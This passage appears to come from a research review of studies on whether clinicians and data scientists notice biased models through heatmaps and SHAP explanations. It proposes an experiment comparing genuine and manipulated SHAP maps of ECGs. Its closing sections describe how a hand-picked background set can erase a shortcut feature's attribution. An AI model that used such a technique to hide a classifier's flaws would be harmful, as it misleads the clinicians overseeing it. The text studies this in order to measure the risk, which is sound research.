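*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, gives the example of a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Heatmaps on the X-rays exposed such shortcuts by highlighting irrelevant signs such as low bone density, but most of the clinicians' loss in accuracy remained. These explanations were not SHAP values, and nobody had manipulated them.

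The heatmaps' benefit with the biased model, about 2.3 points, was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the heatmaps may have undone more than half of the harm or made it slightly worse. If readers do overlook heatmaps that correctly reveal a model's bias, an attacker gains little by hiding the bias from them, because the biased prediction alone causes most of the harm.

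Explanations that show which features led to a recommendation are closer to a SHAP chart. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* tested them with clinicians choosing antidepressants. Clinicians chose correctly 35.7% of the time with no recommendation and 26.2% of the time with a wrong recommendation and a feature-based explanation. This drop combines the effects of the wrong recommendation and its explanation, so it doesn't show that the explanation made the advice more persuasive. When the recommendation was right, the type of explanation made no significant difference.

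### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) tested SHAP itself on a table of US census data. They first watched 11 data scientists examine a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Five used SHAP, and six used a simpler kind of model whose workings can be plotted directly.

The task contained six typical problems. For example, the researchers had replaced the ages of some high earners with 38, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 participants noticed this problem. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems but rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7. One SHAP user reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right".

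A larger survey, with 197 participants, tested something close to manipulated explanations. Of these participants, 51 saw genuine SHAP plots and 46 saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to matter most. Those who saw the rearranged plots were less confident that the model was reasonable. But they rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did, and were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable.

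Confidence in the model changed, but stated willingness to use it did not. Neither measure is a real decision. The manipulation also made an explanation look absurd, which is the opposite of what an attacker would want. A plausible explanation of a bad model would probably be harder to notice.

Across both tools, 5.6% of participants accurately described what the score axis meant in a plot of a single prediction, and more than half did not understand it at all. About two-thirds still rated the model as more ready for deployment than not. Participants with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and gave lower deployment ratings.

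*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) cites a 2019 experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct. In *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023), more experienced participants interpreted SHAP better, but six SHAP users said that its information about misclassified cases only confused them more.

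### Heart specialists and SHAP

The closest evidence for time series consists of opinions. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* (2026), 12 cardiologists read reports on single heartbeats that combined SHAP values with text from a language model. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid.

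The cardiologists all rated the same reports, and the survey did not compare these with false or manipulated ones. A manipulated report that read equally well might have received the same ratings. The paper describes the survey as early feedback, not clinical validation.

*Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026) reports interviews with heart professionals about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. The professionals wanted a dynamic view of measurements over time. They also preferred SHAP to two other kinds of explanation, although some didn't know what a SHAP value was. Preferring SHAP therefore doesn't mean that a reader could spot a false SHAP chart.

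### Readers who ignored explanations or caught errors

Some readers hardly use explanations. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024), 19 intensive-care doctors wore eye-tracking glasses while treating a mannequin. They chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, then saw an AI recommendation with four kinds of explanation on a screen and could change their doses.

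The doctors looked at the screen more often when the recommendation was unsafe, 962 times on average compared with 704 when it was safe. Nearly all of the extra looks were at the recommendation itself. They looked at the explanations 94 times in unsafe cases and 75 times in safe ones, but the study was too small to confirm this difference. The doctors rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings of the four kinds of explanation were unrelated to how often they looked at each kind.

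The doctors' final doses of the blood-pressure drug were much further from the unsafe recommendations than from the safe ones, which suggests that the doctors didn't simply follow bad advice. There was no such difference for fluid.

In the *Nature Medicine* study, doctors resisted wrong AI diagnoses much better than lay readers did. Doctors' accuracy improved most with the prediction alone, by 25.8%, compared with 17.7% with an added explanation, but the difference was not statistically significant. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), AI predictions raised the accuracy of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further improvement.

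*Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports that 82 of 156 nurses at a hospital that used AI to plan their shifts regularly looked at the SHAP explanations, but it did not test whether they understood them. HIV clinicians interviewed for *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (2026) said they would judge an AI system by comparing its output with their own assessment.

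Readers who ignore SHAP charts can't be misled by manipulated ones, but they also miss any warning in the genuine ones. Medical knowledge offers only partial protection, since clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment were 11 percentage points less accurate when shown the biased model's predictions. It also helps mainly when a chart looks wrong. A cardiologist may question a chart that attributes a prediction to the calibration pulse, but has little reason to question one that attributes it to the QRS complex, even if the classifier didn't use that part of the signal.

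### An experiment with manipulated SHAP maps

None of these studies showed readers genuine and manipulated SHAP maps of the same time series and scored their decisions. Such an experiment could use ECGs with confirmed diagnoses and the classifier that relies on the calibration pulse. This classifier labels a sick patient's recording "normal" when it contains the pulse. A genuine map attributes that label to the pulse, which gives the reader a reason to distrust the label.

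A hand-picked background would be a good way to produce the manipulated maps. If every background recording contains the same pulse as the recording being explained, the pulse's attribution falls to zero. The recording, the classifier and the prediction stay the same, so any difference in readers' decisions must come from the map. Altering the signal would not work as well because readers would no longer be judging the same recording.

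Researchers should show each reader each recording once, with the prediction alone, with a genuine map or with a manipulated map, and vary which version each reader sees. Most predictions should be right, as they would be in practice. In Fan and colleagues' study, three-quarters of the answers were wrong, and average trust fell from 4.9 to 4.5 during the session.

The prediction-only version matters for interpreting the results. Suppose readers who see only the prediction correctly diagnose 60% of the patients whom the classifier gets wrong. The maps could then have several effects:

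| How readers respond | Prediction alone | Genuine map | Manipulated map |
|---|---|---|---|
| They ignore all maps | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Any map makes them trust the prediction | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Genuine maps warn them, and manipulated maps have no effect | 60% | 70% | 60% |
| Genuine maps warn them, and manipulated maps reassure them | 60% | 70% | 50% |

A study that compared only the two kinds of map would find no difference in either of the top two rows, even though maps do harm in one of them. In the third row, the manipulation removes a useful warning. In the last row, it also leaves readers worse off than with no map.

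Readers could also estimate the chance of a heart attack before and after seeing the map. Nagendran and colleagues measured the influence of advice in this way:

$$\text{influence}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a doctor starts at 70%, the classifier says 10% and she ends at 40%, the influence is 0.5. But asking for a first estimate may make readers rely less on the AI. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that people in the *Nature Medicine* study relied more on the AI if they saw explanations before forming their own view. Half of the readers should therefore see the map before giving any estimate. All readers should also rate their trust, so that the researchers can check whether trust predicts decisions.

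To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 60% and 70%, the experiment would need about 360 decisions on misclassified recordings for each version. If each reader judged eight such recordings per version, that would take at least 45 readers, and more if their skill varied widely. If the recordings included three correct predictions for every wrong one, each reader would have to judge 96 recordings. Detecting a difference of five percentage points would take about 1,500 decisions per version.

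The researchers could let another group hide parts of the recording and rerun the classifier, which would test on a larger scale what the six law students' results suggest. After the last recording, all readers could decide whether to use the classifier at a hospital whose machines add no pulse, and the researchers could score that decision against the classifier's actual accuracy there. Each reader would make this decision only once, so this part of the study would need many more participants than the diagnosis part.
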